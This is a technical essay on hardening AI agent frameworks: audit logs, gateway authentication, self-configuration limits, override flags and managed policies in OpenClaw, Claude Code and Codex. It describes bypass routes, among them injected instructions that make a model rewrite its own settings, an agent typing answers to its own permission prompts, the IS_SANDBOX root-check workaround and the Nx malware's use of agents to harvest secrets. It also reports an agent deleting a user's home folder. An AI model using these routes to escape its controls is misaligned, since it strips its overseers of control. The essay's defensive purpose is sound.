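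A careful attacker repairs the chain by changing the previous hash in line 4 to 5d08 and recomputing that line's own hash, which becomes, say, 88f3. In a longer log, they would also recompute the hashes in every later line, which takes a computer almost no time. The chain then passes every check. Deleting line 4, the last in the file, is even easier because the three remaining lines already form a valid chain.

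A hash chain needs at least one hash stored where the attacker can't change it. Suppose the framework had sent 17e6 to another company's server at 09:33. The repaired log ends in 88f3, which doesn't match, so the shop knows that somebody changed the file. If the framework sends the latest hash every hour, an attacker can rewrite at most the last hour without being caught. The hashes contain no customer data, and an agent on a ship can send one whenever the ship reaches port.

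### Append-only storage outside the process

An append-only store goes further than a hash chain because it keeps the events themselves. It accepts new records but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones. If the shop's agent sends each event there before paying a refund, the $5,000 refund stays on record even if the attacker later takes over the whole server.

The database itself has to prevent the agent from deleting logs. Anthropic's *Persist sessions to external storage* describes how a developer can copy transcripts to a database and leave out the function that deletes them, which it says suits append-only storage. But an attacker inside the process can still use the database password to delete transcripts directly, so the agent's credential should only allow it to add records.

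An audit record also depends on reliable delivery. Anthropic's SDK tries to send a batch of transcript entries up to three times, then reports an error, drops the batch and lets the agent continue. This is reasonable for resuming conversations, since the SDK normally has a copy on the local disk, but too weak for an audit record of refunds, because an attacker who can block the connection can also keep the evidence on a machine they control. For payments, the framework should wait until the store confirms that it has the event. Every refund then depends on another service, so a maintainer should make this a setting and leave it off for shops that can't accept the delay.

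Even a perfect store preserves only the events it receives. An attacker who controls a process can make it stop sending events, or report a $50 refund while paying $5,000. The shop can catch both by comparing its log each night with the payment company's list of refunds. A refund with no event means something bypassed the framework or suppressed the record, and a hash that doesn't match means the agent paid something other than what it logged.

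## Authentication, and keeping the agent from changing its own settings

When an agent pays a fraudulent $5,000 refund, the log entry shows which agent paid it, but not who gave the agent orders or whether somebody had loosened its settings beforehand. Authentication verifies who gave the orders, but an agent that can edit its own configuration may be able to switch authentication off.

### OpenClaw's control gateway

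OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, launched in November 2025 and spread quickly, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. Its gateway program carries messages between chat apps and the agent and serves a browser control page. Anyone who connects to the gateway as its operator can command the agent, approve its requests and change its settings.

Early versions of OpenClaw let users run the gateway without authentication. The setup program offered a token (a long random string), a password, or "Off (loopback only)". Loopback is the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so other machines can't directly reach a program that listens only there. The note beside "Off" read "Not recommended unless you fully trust local processes", according to OpenClaw's *fix*, the January 2026 code change that removed the option. If a user chose "Off" and also opened the gateway to the network,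 the setup program switched to a token.

The setup program already required authentication for a gateway that listened to the network. The weak point was how the gateway recognised a local connection. If a user runs a reverse proxy, a web server that accepts outside connections and passes them on, on the same machine as the gateway, every visitor from the internet appears to come from that machine. OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026) lists fixes for this in versions 2026.1.24-3 and 2026.1.29. An internet scan that counts the gateways that answer gives an upper limit on how many are open, because some of them may still require a token.

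Version 2026.1.29 removed the authentication mode "none". The gateway now required a token or password, except from users whom Tailscale, a private-network service, had already identified.

The same release fixed a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, that a mandatory token could not have prevented. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers at the security company DepthFirst had found that a malicious website could steal a user's token and take full control of the gateway after one click. The gateway was checking tokens, but the attacker had a valid one. Maintainers who make authentication mandatory still have to protect the token, especially if it never expires and gives access to everything.

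### How "none" came back

Going by the version numbers, the removal of the "none" authentication mode lasted about three weeks. OpenClaw (2026) restored it in version 2026.2.19 for "intentional open loopback setups", which the January release had blocked. *Access control*, an unofficial reference from February 2026, lists four authentication modes and calls "none" the most dangerous. Its list therefore matches the product after the mode returned, not the earlier version described in the January notes.

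The mode came back in a narrower form. According to the code change by OpenClaw:

- a user has to write "none" in the settings file, because the setup program doesn't offer it;
- the gateway logs a warning at startup that all connections are unauthenticated;
- it refuses to start in this mode if it would listen beyond loopback;
- if the settings file doesn't choose a mode and contains no token or password, the gateway generates a token and saves it.

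The last change probably protects the most people, since it covers everyone who never thought about authentication. Until then, OpenClaw's FAQ told users who wanted an open local gateway to delete the authentication settings, although the January notes said that a token or password was mandatory. A missing setting is a poor way to record a dangerous choice because it looks the same as an oversight. "None" still takes priority even if the file also contains a token, so an auditor who finds a token can't conclude that the gateway requires it.

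OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes the current defaults. Authentication is on, even for loopback. The gateway listens only on loopback, except in a container, where it listens on every address but won't start without configured authentication. The guide lists only three authentication modes, which are token, password and trusted proxy (where a proxy authenticates the user). But it also describes what happens "when auth mode is none", so that option evidently still exists.

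The gateway also rejects blank tokens, placeholders copied from published examples, and the words "undefined" and "null". JavaScript programs can produce those two words by accident when a value is missing. Version 2026.1.30 fixed a bug that could turn the default token into "undefined". A gateway with that token would have looked protected to its owner, but any programmer might have guessed the token.

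### Gaps beside the main check

Three other fixes from early 2026 closed gaps in existing checks. Before version 2026.2.2, the gateway could skip its check of the connecting device if the request contained a token, without first confirming that the token was correct (rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity in OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database). GitLab's *GHSA-hff7-ccv5-52f8* (2026) reports that the exception for Tailscale users, which was meant for the control page's connection, also let ordinary web requests bypass the token or password. The local routes for controlling a browser needed no authentication until OpenClaw (2026) required it in version 2026.2.12.

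These are failures of complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access. Removing "none" from the settings did not fix any of them. A maintainer who locks authentication should list every route into the program and send each one through the same function, as with tool calls.

OpenClaw's shared token gives anyone who holds it full operator access, even when a request specifies narrower rights. If the shop's approval page worked this way, the employee who approves $60 refunds could also raise the refund limit. The shop needs separate credentials for approving refunds and for changing settings.

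For the shop's framework, authentication on any connection from another machine is a good hard requirement. Strangers' money and addresses are at stake, the framework can enforce the requirement on any operating system by refusing to listen without authentication, and an automatically generated token takes the developer a minute to set up. An override for loopback is reasonable for testing, but only if nothing untrusted runs on the machine. The agent's shell commands are also local processes, so if the gateway accepts loopback connections without authentication, a misled model can connect from the shell and give orders as the operator. The framework should therefore refuse the override whenever the shell tool runs outside a sandbox.

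A token offers little protection against a shell that can read the file it is stored in. OpenClaw saves its generated token in the settings file so that local programs can use it. The shop's framework could instead store only a hash of a long random token, which is enough to check a login but can't be used to log in.

### Why the model is a separate party

A developer who edits a settings file knows whether the machine is a test server and is responsible for what happens on it. A model making the same edit may be following instructions from the last web page it read. OpenClaw advises users to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage that manipulation can do.

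A lock that applies only to the model also hinders very few deployments, since a developer can still change the setting in the file. In the earlier comparison, the full lock on payments, which applied to developers too, failed because it hindered 3,000 deployments. The model-only lock does remove some convenience, because users can no longer ask the agent in chat to reconfigure itself.

OpenClaw offers that convenience through a tool, also called gateway, that lets the agent edit its configuration. Only the owner's sessions can use it. That restriction doesn't keep an attacker out, because instructions injected through a web page reach the model inside the owner's session.

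The maintainers therefore kept a list of settings that the tool must not change. They updated the list by hand, and it fell behind as the product gained settings. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published in May as GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, reports that this let a manipulated model write unsafe values for settings that affected command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's policies. The changes could survive a restart, so the attack could outlast the conversation that caused it. The maintainers rated the severity high even though only owners could reach the tool, because the model "is not a trusted principal".

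Version 2026.4.23 reversed the logic. The tool now accepts changes only to a short list of settings: some prompt and model settings, and the rules for when the agent responds to a mention in a group chat.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is a reason to prefer a list of permissions to a list of prohibitions. The OpenClaw case adds another, which is that a list of prohibitions gets worse as developers add settings, even if nobody changes the list. Suppose each release adds ten settings, two of them sensitive, and the maintainers remember to forbid nine out of ten sensitive settings. After 50 releases, they have added 100 sensitive settings and left ten open to the model. If they had kept a list of permissions and forgotten just as often, they would only have left out a few harmless settings.

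Even the settings an agent is permitted to change can be risky. An agent that can rewrite its own prompt may be able to store an attacker's instructions there for later conversations. One that can choose its own model might switch to one of the cheaper ones, which attempted more unauthorised actions in the test that Mellafe Zuvic summarises. A support agent that reads strangers' messages all day is safest if it can't change any settings. OpenClaw recommends denying the gateway tool entirely to agents that handle untrusted content, along with the tool that schedules future jobs, since a scheduled job also persists after the conversation ends.

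The fix also covers only one way of reaching the settings. By default, OpenClaw runs shell commands on the host without asking, normally under the account that owns the settings file, so a command could edit the file directly and bypass the list. OpenClaw's documentation treats anyone who can modify that file as a trusted operator, yet the default gives an untrusted model the same ability. The list reliably protects the settings only when a sandbox or a separate account keeps the shell from editing the file.

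### Protected paths in Claude Code and Codex

Coding agents have a harder version of this problem because their job is to edit files, and some of those files control the agent. Claude Code's list of protected paths includes the agent's own settings, the files that connect it to MCP servers, and the local copy of an organisation's policy. It also includes Git's internal folder and the scripts a shell runs when it opens. An agent that can't change its permissions could otherwise plant a command in one of those places and wait for the developer to run it.

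An allow rule in a settings file can't approve writes to protected paths in advance, because Claude Code checks the path before it reads those rules. According to Anthropic, manual mode then prompts the user, auto mode sends the write to the classifier, and bypassPermissions mode allows it. If a separate setting confines writes to the working folders, the file tools refuse to edit settings files in every permission mode.

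In manual mode, when the agent tries to edit its configuration folder, the prompt can offer to allow all such edits for the rest of the session. A tired user who accepts lets the model edit the file that holds its permissions. A framework for unattended agents should leave out that option.

Codex uses its sandbox instead. In its ordinary mode the agent can write to the project folder, but OpenAI's documentation lists subfolders that stay read-only, including .git and .codex, where Codex keeps project settings. The operating system enforces this on every sandboxed command, so a script can't get around it by writing to those folders directly. The drawback is that some routine work, such as committing a change to Git, may need approval to run outside the sandbox.

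| Product | What the model cannot freely change | What enforces the limit | How the developer gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | All but a few settings, when it uses the settings tool | The gateway's code | Edits the file by hand |
| Claude Code | Its settings, Git data, shell startup files and similar paths | The permission check, through a prompt or a classifier | Starts the session in bypassPermissions mode |
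| Codex | Configuration and Git folders inside the project | The operating system, at Codex's request | Turns off the sandbox with "danger-full-access" |

Developers can get around the limits in all three. Codex's limit is the firmest while its sandbox is on, because it doesn't depend on recognising what a command will do.

Claude Code also prevents anyone from entering bypassPermissions mode during a session that started without it enabled, so injected text can't get the agent to turn it on. One environment variable removes the remaining prompt before commands that would delete a home directory or an entire disk. Claude Code reads that variable only from the environment in which the user launched it and ignores it in settings files. The variable also has no effect in a second copy of Claude Code that the agent starts from its own shell, though Anthropic warns users not to treat this limit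 as a security boundary.

A model can also imitate the user. If Claude Code runs in a terminal that other programs can type into, the agent could send keystrokes to its own window and answer its own permission prompts. In auto mode, the classifier blocks this by default as an attempt to change the agent's own permissions or oversight, and it also blocks the agent from launching another agent without approvals or a sandbox. But a classifier can miss these attempts. A framework whose approval page requires an employee's separate login doesn't have to detect fake keystrokes.

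### When the developer and the model write to the same file

Suppose the shop keeps its greeting, refund limit and authentication mode in one file, agent.toml, and the developer lets the agent edit the file to improve the greeting. If someone later raises the refund limit to $5,000, the framework can't determine from the file whether the developer or the agent did it, because the file doesn't record who wrote each line. The framework therefore has to treat the whole file as no more trustworthy than its least trusted writer, which here is the model.

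Checking the model's edits before saving them helps only if every edit goes through the check. Reading the settings file only at startup, as Hermes does with its "yolo" setting, prevents a change of mode during a run, but an edit to the file still takes effect at the next restart.

The better remedy is to split the settings into two files. The agent can write to preferences.toml, where the framework accepts only the greeting and perhaps the language, and treats any other entry as an error. The refund limit and the authentication mode stay in agent.toml, which belongs to the developer's account. The agent runs under a different account that can read agent.toml but not change it. The framework also has to ignore safety settings from any other source the agent can influence, such as a file in its working folder or an instruction in the chat.

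Claude Code applies part of this idea. A project's settings file, which may come from a stranger's repository or contain the agent's own edits, can't start a session in auto or bypassPermissions mode. The user must choose those modes in their personal settings or at launch, or an administrator must set them. But allow rules in the project's file still take effect, so the separation is incomplete.

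Symbolic links can also undermine the separation. A settings file may be a link to a file stored elsewhere, and many developers use such links to keep their settings in a shared folder. If the framework protects only the link, the agent can edit the file it points to. Claude Code protects both. Enforcing the rule through account permissions avoids most of this problem, provided the agent can't replace the link or the folder that contains it.

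The agent can still suggest changes. It might report that customers keep asking for refunds of $55 and propose a limit of $60, which the developer can enter in agent.toml. A manipulated model could make a bad proposal sound sensible, so the approval screen should show the old and new values, read directly from the files, and leave out the model's explanation.

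## How to design an override

Most safety layers will stay removable, so the design of the override matters. A maintainer has to decide what to call it, who may set it and from where, how long it lasts, when it applies and what record it leaves. Suppose the shop's developer turns off refund approval for a ten-minute test. If the override doesn't expire and leaves no record, refunds will probably still go out without approval the next morning.

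### How Claude Code's bypass mode starts

Claude Code's broadest override is `bypassPermissions` mode, which a user can start with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Tool calls then run without a prompt, unless they match a deny or ask rule or are on a short list of calls that always need a person's approval. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines.

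An override should leave every other protection unchanged until someone switches it on. The user has to enable bypassPermissions mode at launch, but a second flag, --allow-dangerously-skip-permissions, makes the mode available without starting it. Anthropic describes two side effects of this flag. In a terminal session, plan mode stops blocking edits, although its purpose is to have Claude propose changes before making any. If auto mode is also enabled, a user who presses Shift+Tab to get from plan mode to auto mode passes through bypassPermissions.

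The first time a user launches Claude Code interactively with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. If they decline, Claude Code exits. Otherwise it saves the answer and doesn't ask again. Non-interactive runs, such as scripts, never show the dialog. Even people who use the mode may not understand it. In Composio's *Claude Code’s --dangerously-skip-permissions*, a developer recounts losing files that Git wasn't tracking after the agent acted without asking, and only then learning what the flag does.

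On Linux and macOS, the mode won't start when Claude Code runs as root, the account that can change any file on the machine. Anthropic makes an exception for recognised sandboxes. According to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), Anthropic doesn't document what counts as one, but a user read the code of version 2.1.139 and found that setting the environment variable IS_SANDBOX to 1 was enough. A user can therefore pass the check without being in a sandbox. The check still stops people who run the agent as root without thinking, which is probably the more common case.

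According to Morph, a repository's own settings files have not been able to start the mode since 1 September 2026. A session in a repository with that setting now starts in Manual mode.

### The deletion prompt that survived bypass mode

Bypass mode still shows some prompts, including one before a command that would delete a critical directory. The check covers the deletion commands rm and rmdir when they target the root of the disk, a top-level folder, the user's home folder, or the working folder and its parents. Docker recounts an accident of the kind this check is meant to prevent, which a user reported in December 2025. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran a command that deleted three folders and "~/", which stands for the home folder.

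The check also flags commands that are usually harmless. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties the folder stored in the variable DIR, but if DIR is empty, it deletes everything on the disk. DIR usually has a value, so the confirmation prompt only causes a delay, but in an unattended run nobody is there to answer it.

The history of this prompt overlaps with that of a similar one, which appeared before writes to protected folders such as .git and .claude. The software company TrueFoundry describes the early history, and the release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.126* record the change in May. The later dates come from Anthropic's changelog, Morph and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

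| Date in 2026 | Version | What changed in bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before May | 2.1.78 | Writes to protected folders prompt the user |
| 1 May | 2.1.126 | Those prompts disappear, but dangerous deletions still prompt "as a safety net" |
| 15 September | 2.1.273 | A deletion can no longer avoid the prompt by running in a subshell |
| 18 September | 2.1.277 | The prompt names the flagged command and suggests a safer way to write it |
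| 23 September | 2.1.281 | A prompt that nobody answers within two minutes becomes a refusal |
| 22 October | 2.1.309 | The desktop app and VS Code refuse the command immediately |
| 22 October to 4 November | 2.1.311 | A new environment variable can remove the deletion prompt |
| 21 November | 2.1.330 | More deletion commands prompt the user |

The variable is called CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. Anthropic tells users to set it only in an isolated environment whose contents they are willing to lose, but doesn't explain in its documentation why it added the variable. It does give a reason in the changelog for the immediate refusals of 22 October: "so unattended sessions keep going" (Anthropic). The variable is probably for people who also need unattended sessions to keep going but want the deletion to run. In a related GitHub issue, users had asked for bypass mode to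 skip every prompt about the .claude folder.

Setting the variable is often not enough to remove the prompt. Besides ignoring it in settings files and in copies of Claude Code that the agent starts, Anthropic lists other conditions under which it has no effect:

- the session is in any mode other than bypassPermissions;
- the desktop app or the VS Code chat panel runs the session, or Claude Code started it in the background;
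- a deny or ask rule covers the shell, file-editing or file-reading tool, even if somebody removes the rule during the session;
- something else handles permission prompts, such as a hook or a developer's callback;
- a setting that blocks reads outside the working folders is on;
- Claude Code can't read the organisation's policy or, on Windows, the registry where that policy may be stored.

Several of these conditions keep the prompt if anyone has written a rule for the shell tool or arranged to answer prompts, because that person evidently wants some control. The prompt also stays if a policy can't be read, since the policy might forbid skipping it. A framework could design its own overrides this way so that one person's flag doesn't cancel another person's precaution.

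The drawback is that a user may set the variable and see no change, so Claude Code prints a line at startup to show whether the variable is working. An application built on the SDK receives that line only if the developer has chosen to receive error output, so a missing line doesn't show whether the variable is working. If the developer hasn't chosen to receive that output, deletions could run without a prompt or any visible notice.

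### Whether a floor that hinders work will survive

A floor is a protection that remains even when the main override is on. The prompt for protected folders was a floor in bypass mode, but it interrupted people who had explicitly asked for no interruptions, and Anthropic removed it from that mode. This suggests that if a floor gets in users' way, they will eventually get it weakened or removed.

The deletion prompt fits that account only partly. It is still on by default, and Anthropic extended it to more commands within a month of adding the variable. On Windows, Claude Code blocks the PowerShell command Remove-Item from deleting system folders in every mode, and Anthropic says the block stays even when users turn off a similar check. So a check that users can't turn off can last, at least when the harm it prevents is severe and few people need to do what it blocks.

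The prompt for protected folders had exceptions for some folders but no switch of its own, so when Anthropic gave in, everyone in bypass mode lost it. With the deletion prompt, only people who set the variable lose the protection. Two cases can't establish a rule, and a damaged settings folder is usually easier to repair than a deleted home folder. But they suggest that an exemption can help preserve a floor by letting people who object to it opt out without removing it for everyone else.

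Maintainers can often remove the obstruction without adding an override. When Claude Code refuses a dangerous deletion, it explains how to rewrite the command. If the agent writes "${DIR:?}" instead of "$DIR", the shell stops with an error when the variable is empty, and the command passes the check. The agent can make this change without a human present. After three unanswered prompts in a session, Claude Code refuses further dangerous deletions immediately, so the agent doesn't wait two minutes for each one.

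An exemption is also supposed to be better than a patched copy, whose owner may miss security fixes. Suppose a developer had removed the deletion check from their copy on 22 October and stopped upgrading. The copy would lack two repairs that Releasebot lists in the early-November release 2.1.319: one for a way to hide part of a command from the permission checks, and one for an escape from the sandbox. Neither repair involves the deletion prompt. Such patching is plausible, since at least one user had already read the root check in the shipped program. That doesn't show that anyone patched out the deletion prompt, so the argument for the exemption depends on the security fixes a patched copy would miss rather than on how many developers have patched theirs.

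The exemption could be narrower. It covers everything the deletion check flags, including commands that Claude Code can't fully parse. Anthropic also offers narrower switches. One turns off the prompt for deletions on mounted drives, and another turns it off when the deletion target consists only of another command's output. A developer whose build folder is on a USB drive needs only the mounted-drive switch. A good prompt would name the narrowest switch that solves the user's problem, because a user who has to search for one may find the broadest first.

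### What a frightening name can do

The programmer Simon Willison points out that there is a reason the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag has "that scary name". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the flag "unsafe in most situations". The name may deter newcomers, but regular users can get used to it. Granola's *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* argues that engineers who keep the prompts end up approving everything anyway, and its author is more nervous about those engineers than about the ones who use the flag. The low refusal rates in Anthropic's study of testers support the claim about approvals, but not the claim that the flag is the only safe mode. A person who approves too much still has a chance to stop something, and the flag alone doesn't replace the prompts with a sandbox.

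Warnings in names also become less effective as products add more of them. Once "dangerously" was in use, Anthropic needed "even more dangerously" for the next step, and that name still leaves out the deletion of files. A reviewer would learn more from a name that describes the consequence, such as "delete home folder without asking", than from another adverb.

OpenAI's Codex does better with --dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox, which names both layers it removes, though its short alias, --yolo, does not. Codex also has separate settings for approvals and the sandbox, so a developer who is tired of prompts can turn them off and keep the operating system's limits on files and network access. Maintainers should offer one override per layer, because a combined switch makes people give up a protection they had no complaint about.

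OpenClaw puts the word "dangerously" in the names of several settings. One of them, dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth, turns off the check on devices that connect to OpenClaw's browser control page. The security audit command reports dangerous settings that are on. This helps an administrator who inherits someone else's installation, but only if they run the command. An audit that searched only for "dangerously" would miss the authentication mode "none", which is at least as risky as some settings with that label.

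LangChain applied the idea to function calls in 2024, when its add-on packages began to require parameters such as allow_dangerous_deserialization. Without this parameter, a program gets an error when it tries to load a saved search index in a file format that can run hidden code. Similarly, allow_dangerous_code lets a program run code that a model wrote, and allow_dangerous_requests lets it send web requests that a model composed.

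These parameters have two advantages over a flag or an environment variable. They apply to one component, and they sit in the source code, where a reviewer can find them with a text search. But the error message names the parameter, so a developer in a hurry can paste it in without considering whether the file is trustworthy. Android developers did much the same with the advertising library's network settings. A better error message would first describe a safe alternative, such as rebuilding the index from the original documents.

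### The Nx compromise

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, on npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed one, a script searched the machine for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and started any it found with the flag that skips approvals and a prompt to search for files likely to contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

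The malware was already running under the developer's account and could read the same files, so the flags gave it no new rights. They did let it delegate part of the search to a capable program that the developer had installed and trusted. Security software that looks for suspicious code may also be less likely to detect a plain-English request to a familiar tool.

A command-line flag doesn't show that a person consented, since any program running under the same account can pass the same flag. Most of Claude Code's present restrictions would not have stopped the malware. It started a new session, so it could meet the requirement to enable the mode at launch. A non-interactive run shows no warning dialog, and the restriction on root probably didn't apply to the developer's account. Even where Claude Code requires a recorded acceptance, as it does for background sessions, the record is in a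 settings file that the malware could edit.

An override can resist a local program only if it depends on something that program can't supply, such as a policy that an administrator controls, a confirmation on another device, or a credential that the developer's account can't read. For a coding agent, requiring one of these at every launch would be a lot of trouble for a modest gain, since malware could search the disk without the agent. The gain could be larger for the shop, where a malicious package on the server may be able to start the agent but have no other way to pay refunds. If the package could also trigger an override that lets refunds through, it would gain that ability.

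### How often developers use overrides

The most direct evidence on how often people use such flags is Anthropic's finding that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The figure counts sessions, not people, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. It also doesn't separate sessions on a developer's own laptop from those in a disposable container, where Anthropic recommends the mode.

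Morph cites a better-known figure, Anthropic's March 2026 report that users approved 93% of permission prompts, to explain why the flag exists. That may explain the demand for the flag, but users who approve most prompts are still using the permission check, so the figure doesn't measure how often people turn it off.

The cost comparison for the payment rule assumes that 20% of deployments would switch the layer off if they could. At 25%, the yearly benefit of the lock with an exemption would rise from $400,000 to $500,000. The figure for coding agents may not carry over to payments, where developers see fewer prompts and have more to lose, but it makes 20% look like a reasonable guess rather than an alarmist one. The benefit would be smaller if most bypass sessions run in containers, because the people who switch a layer off would then be at less risk than average.

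Maintainers can collect better evidence from their own users, if those users agree to share it. Claude Code can export an event for each permission decision, and since 15 October Anthropic has included the permission mode in that event. An organisation that collects these events can count the tool calls that ran in bypass mode and see which machines they ran on. It can then ask the developers who used those machines what they were trying to do.

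### An override for the shop's refunds

Suppose a supplier recalls a faulty kettle and the shop has to pay 120 refunds of $30 each overnight. The framework requires approval for payments by default, and no employee will be awake to give it, so the developer needs an override for one night.

| Choice | Design |
|---|---|
| Name | pay_refunds_without_approval |
| Who may set it | The developer, with the credential for changing settings |
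| From where | agent.toml, which the agent can read but not change |
| How long | Until 06:00 the next morning |
| Conditions | At most $50 per refund and $4,000 in total, paid only to the original card |
| Record | A line at startup, an event when the override begins and ends, and a mark on every refund it lets through |

The recall costs $3,600, which leaves $400 to spare. If an attacker misleads the agent that night, the shop can lose at most $4,000. A plain switch with the same nightly limit but no end date could cost $120,000 if nobody noticed for 30 nights. The end date matters most because it protects the shop even if the developer forgets about the override. Claude Code's approvals to control the user's computer now expire too. According to Releasebot, they end after two hours without use, or at the latest 24 hours after the user gave them.

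The framework should refuse to start if the override's end date is missing, and should ignore any override entry it can't read. It should not accept the override from an environment variable. People often set such variables in a file that runs whenever they open a terminal, and every program they start from that terminal inherits the value. Anthropic accepts this risk for its deletion variable and tells users who see an unexpected startup notice to check that file.

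Without the mark on each refund, an auditor reading the log later would see 120 approved payments and might assume an employee had looked at them. The startup line is for the developer, who may open the program the next day for another reason and notice that the override is still in the file.

Some developers will object that an end date makes them keep renewing the override. A shop that pays small refunds every night would soon write a script to renew it, and the end date would then protect nobody. That shop needs a permanent rule instead of an override. The developer can write a check in code that allows refunds of up to $50 to the original card, and a colleague can review it. If many developers renew the same override every week, the maintainers should add a matching rule as a supported option.

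## Locks held by an organisation or a hosting service

A maintainer can leave a layer removable but let someone other than the developer decide whether to remove it. The shop's owner could forbid the refund override on the live server and leave the developer free to use it on a test laptop. For this to work, the framework has to read a policy that the developer can't edit. This arrangement suits layers where no single setting is right for every user, because an administrator, unlike a maintainer, knows where the agent runs.

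### Codex's requirements file

An administrator can give Codex two kinds of settings, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. Managed defaults are starting values. They override the user's own file and command-line settings at launch, but the user can change them during a session, and Codex restores them the next time it starts. Requirements are limits that the user can't override. They go in a file called requirements.toml, where two lines are enough to rule out full access:

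```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

The first line leaves out "never", the policy under which Codex doesn't ask for approval. The second leaves out "danger-full-access", which turns off the sandbox. Together, the two lines also block the --yolo flag. If a developer's settings contain a forbidden value, Codex uses a permitted one and notifies the developer.

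The two kinds of settings overlap in one place. To stay compatible with older versions, Codex treats an approval policy or sandbox mode in the managed defaults file as the only permitted value, so an administrator who meant to suggest a setting may have locked it.

Command rules in requirements.toml can only add restrictions. Each rule must either prompt the user or forbid the command, and if it conflicts with a user's own rule, the stricter decision applies. A badly written rule may block useful work or match nothing, but it can't cancel a developer's own precautions.

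Codex looks for its lists of permitted modes first in OpenAI's cloud, then in macOS device management, then in a file on the machine. For each setting, it uses the first list it finds, even if a later one is stricter. So if the cloud policy permits full access and the file on the shop's server forbids it, the developer can use full access on that server.

The protection also varies by operating system. An administrator can forbid Codex to read files such as login keys, but on native Windows the ban covers Codex's file tools but not its shell commands.

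Cloud requirements apply only to people who sign in with ChatGPT on a Business or Enterprise plan, so an organisation that relies on them has to control how people sign in. OpenAI (2026) says it does this by requiring its own staff to use the company's workspace. It also requires the sandbox and limits web searches to cached pages. Its sample settings log what employees type to Codex, although the product documentation advises against this unless company policy explicitly allows it. Developers may reasonably accept a locked sandbox and still object to the logging.

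### Claude Code's managed settings

Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a similar policy, which outranks the settings of users and projects. Three of its entries are the most relevant here:

- `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode`, set to "disable", blocks the mode that skips approvals.
- `permissions.disableAutoMode`, set to "disable", blocks the mode in which a classifier replaces most approval requests. Sessions already in auto mode leave it when the policy arrives.
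- `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, set to true, makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users and projects. An administrator has to copy any deny rules worth keeping into the policy.

Programs built with the Claude Agent SDK load this policy too, even if their developer set the SDK to ignore the other settings files. If the shop had used that SDK, its owner could have locked the agent's permission rules without changing the agent's code.

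Claude Code can receive a policy from Anthropic's servers, from device management or from a file on the machine. By default, it uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. If an administrator installs a file that permits only managed rules, and a colleague later sets a default model in the higher-ranked web console, developers' own rules start working again. Claude Code doesn't warn anyone, although its status command lists the source it skipped. Administrators can choose to merge the sources instead, so that the strictest value of each lock applies. A framework should merge them by default, because administrators wouldn't expect setting a default model to unlock permissions.

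A central policy is also a target for attackers, because whoever controls it can use hooks to run commands on every developer's machine. In an interactive session, Claude Code therefore asks the user to approve new hooks from the server and exits if they refuse. Non-interactive runs can't show the prompt, so they apply the hooks for that run without approval.

Developers can't override these locks in their own settings, but a determined developer can still get around them. Someone with administrator rights on the machine can edit the policy file, and the policy doesn't apply to someone who calls the model from another program. Codex's code is public, so a developer can build a copy without the checks. A policy from Anthropic's servers is even easier to avoid, because Claude Code doesn't fetch it if the user has set an environment variable that points to a different model provider. Anthropic's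 *Server-managed settings* calls this kind of policy "a client-side control, not a security boundary". It recommends device management for stronger enforcement, since the operating system can then protect the policy from the user.

An employer can deter or block modified copies of a framework in ways the maintainer can't. An employee who builds one to escape a company rule can't easily call it an accident, and the company can restrict which programs run on its machines.

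### When the policy cannot be loaded

When Codex or Claude Code can't load its policy, whether the program runs without it depends on what went wrong.

| Program | What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The fetch from the cloud fails and there is no valid saved copy | Starts without the cloud requirements |
| Claude Code | The fetch fails on a machine that has never had the policy | Starts without the server's policy and warns in interactive sessions |
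| Claude Code | The fetch fails and the administrator has required a fresh copy | Exits |
| Claude Code | The user signs in through a company gateway that doesn't respond | Exits |
| Claude Code | The policy file on the machine isn't valid JSON | Refuses to start |
| Claude Code | The operating system denies access to the policy file, and no other source supplies a policy | Starts without it |

The first row follows OpenAI's documentation as of June 2026 and may be out of date. A version of Codex from earlier in the year stopped with an error in that situation for Business and Enterprise accounts, and *Add cloud-managed config layer support* (joeflorencio-openai, 2026) was still changing how Codex handles cloud settings at the end of May. An administrator can check the current behaviour by blocking the fetch on a test machine with no saved copy.

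The last row describes an easy mistake. An administrator trying to protect the policy might make the file readable only by root. Claude Code runs under the developer's account, so it can't read the file and starts without the policy. The file needs to be readable by everyone and writable only by the administrator.

Failing closed causes little extra disruption for Claude Code users, because the server that delivers the policy also runs the model. A developer who can't reach it usually couldn't have done any work anyway. However, a fault that affects only the policy service could stop a whole company from starting Claude Code. Anthropic leaves failing closed off by default, though it can impose it on an organisation. An administrator who wants it from the first launch has to put the setting in device management or a file, because a new machine hasn't yet received anything from the server.

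Claude Code also has intermediate responses to a policy it can't fully read. If one entry is unreadable and has only one restrictive value, Claude Code uses that value. If it can't read a list of denied actions, it doesn't apply the accompanying list of allowed actions either, so permissions never apply without their limits. If it can't read the policy at all, it keeps the deletion prompt regardless of the user's settings.

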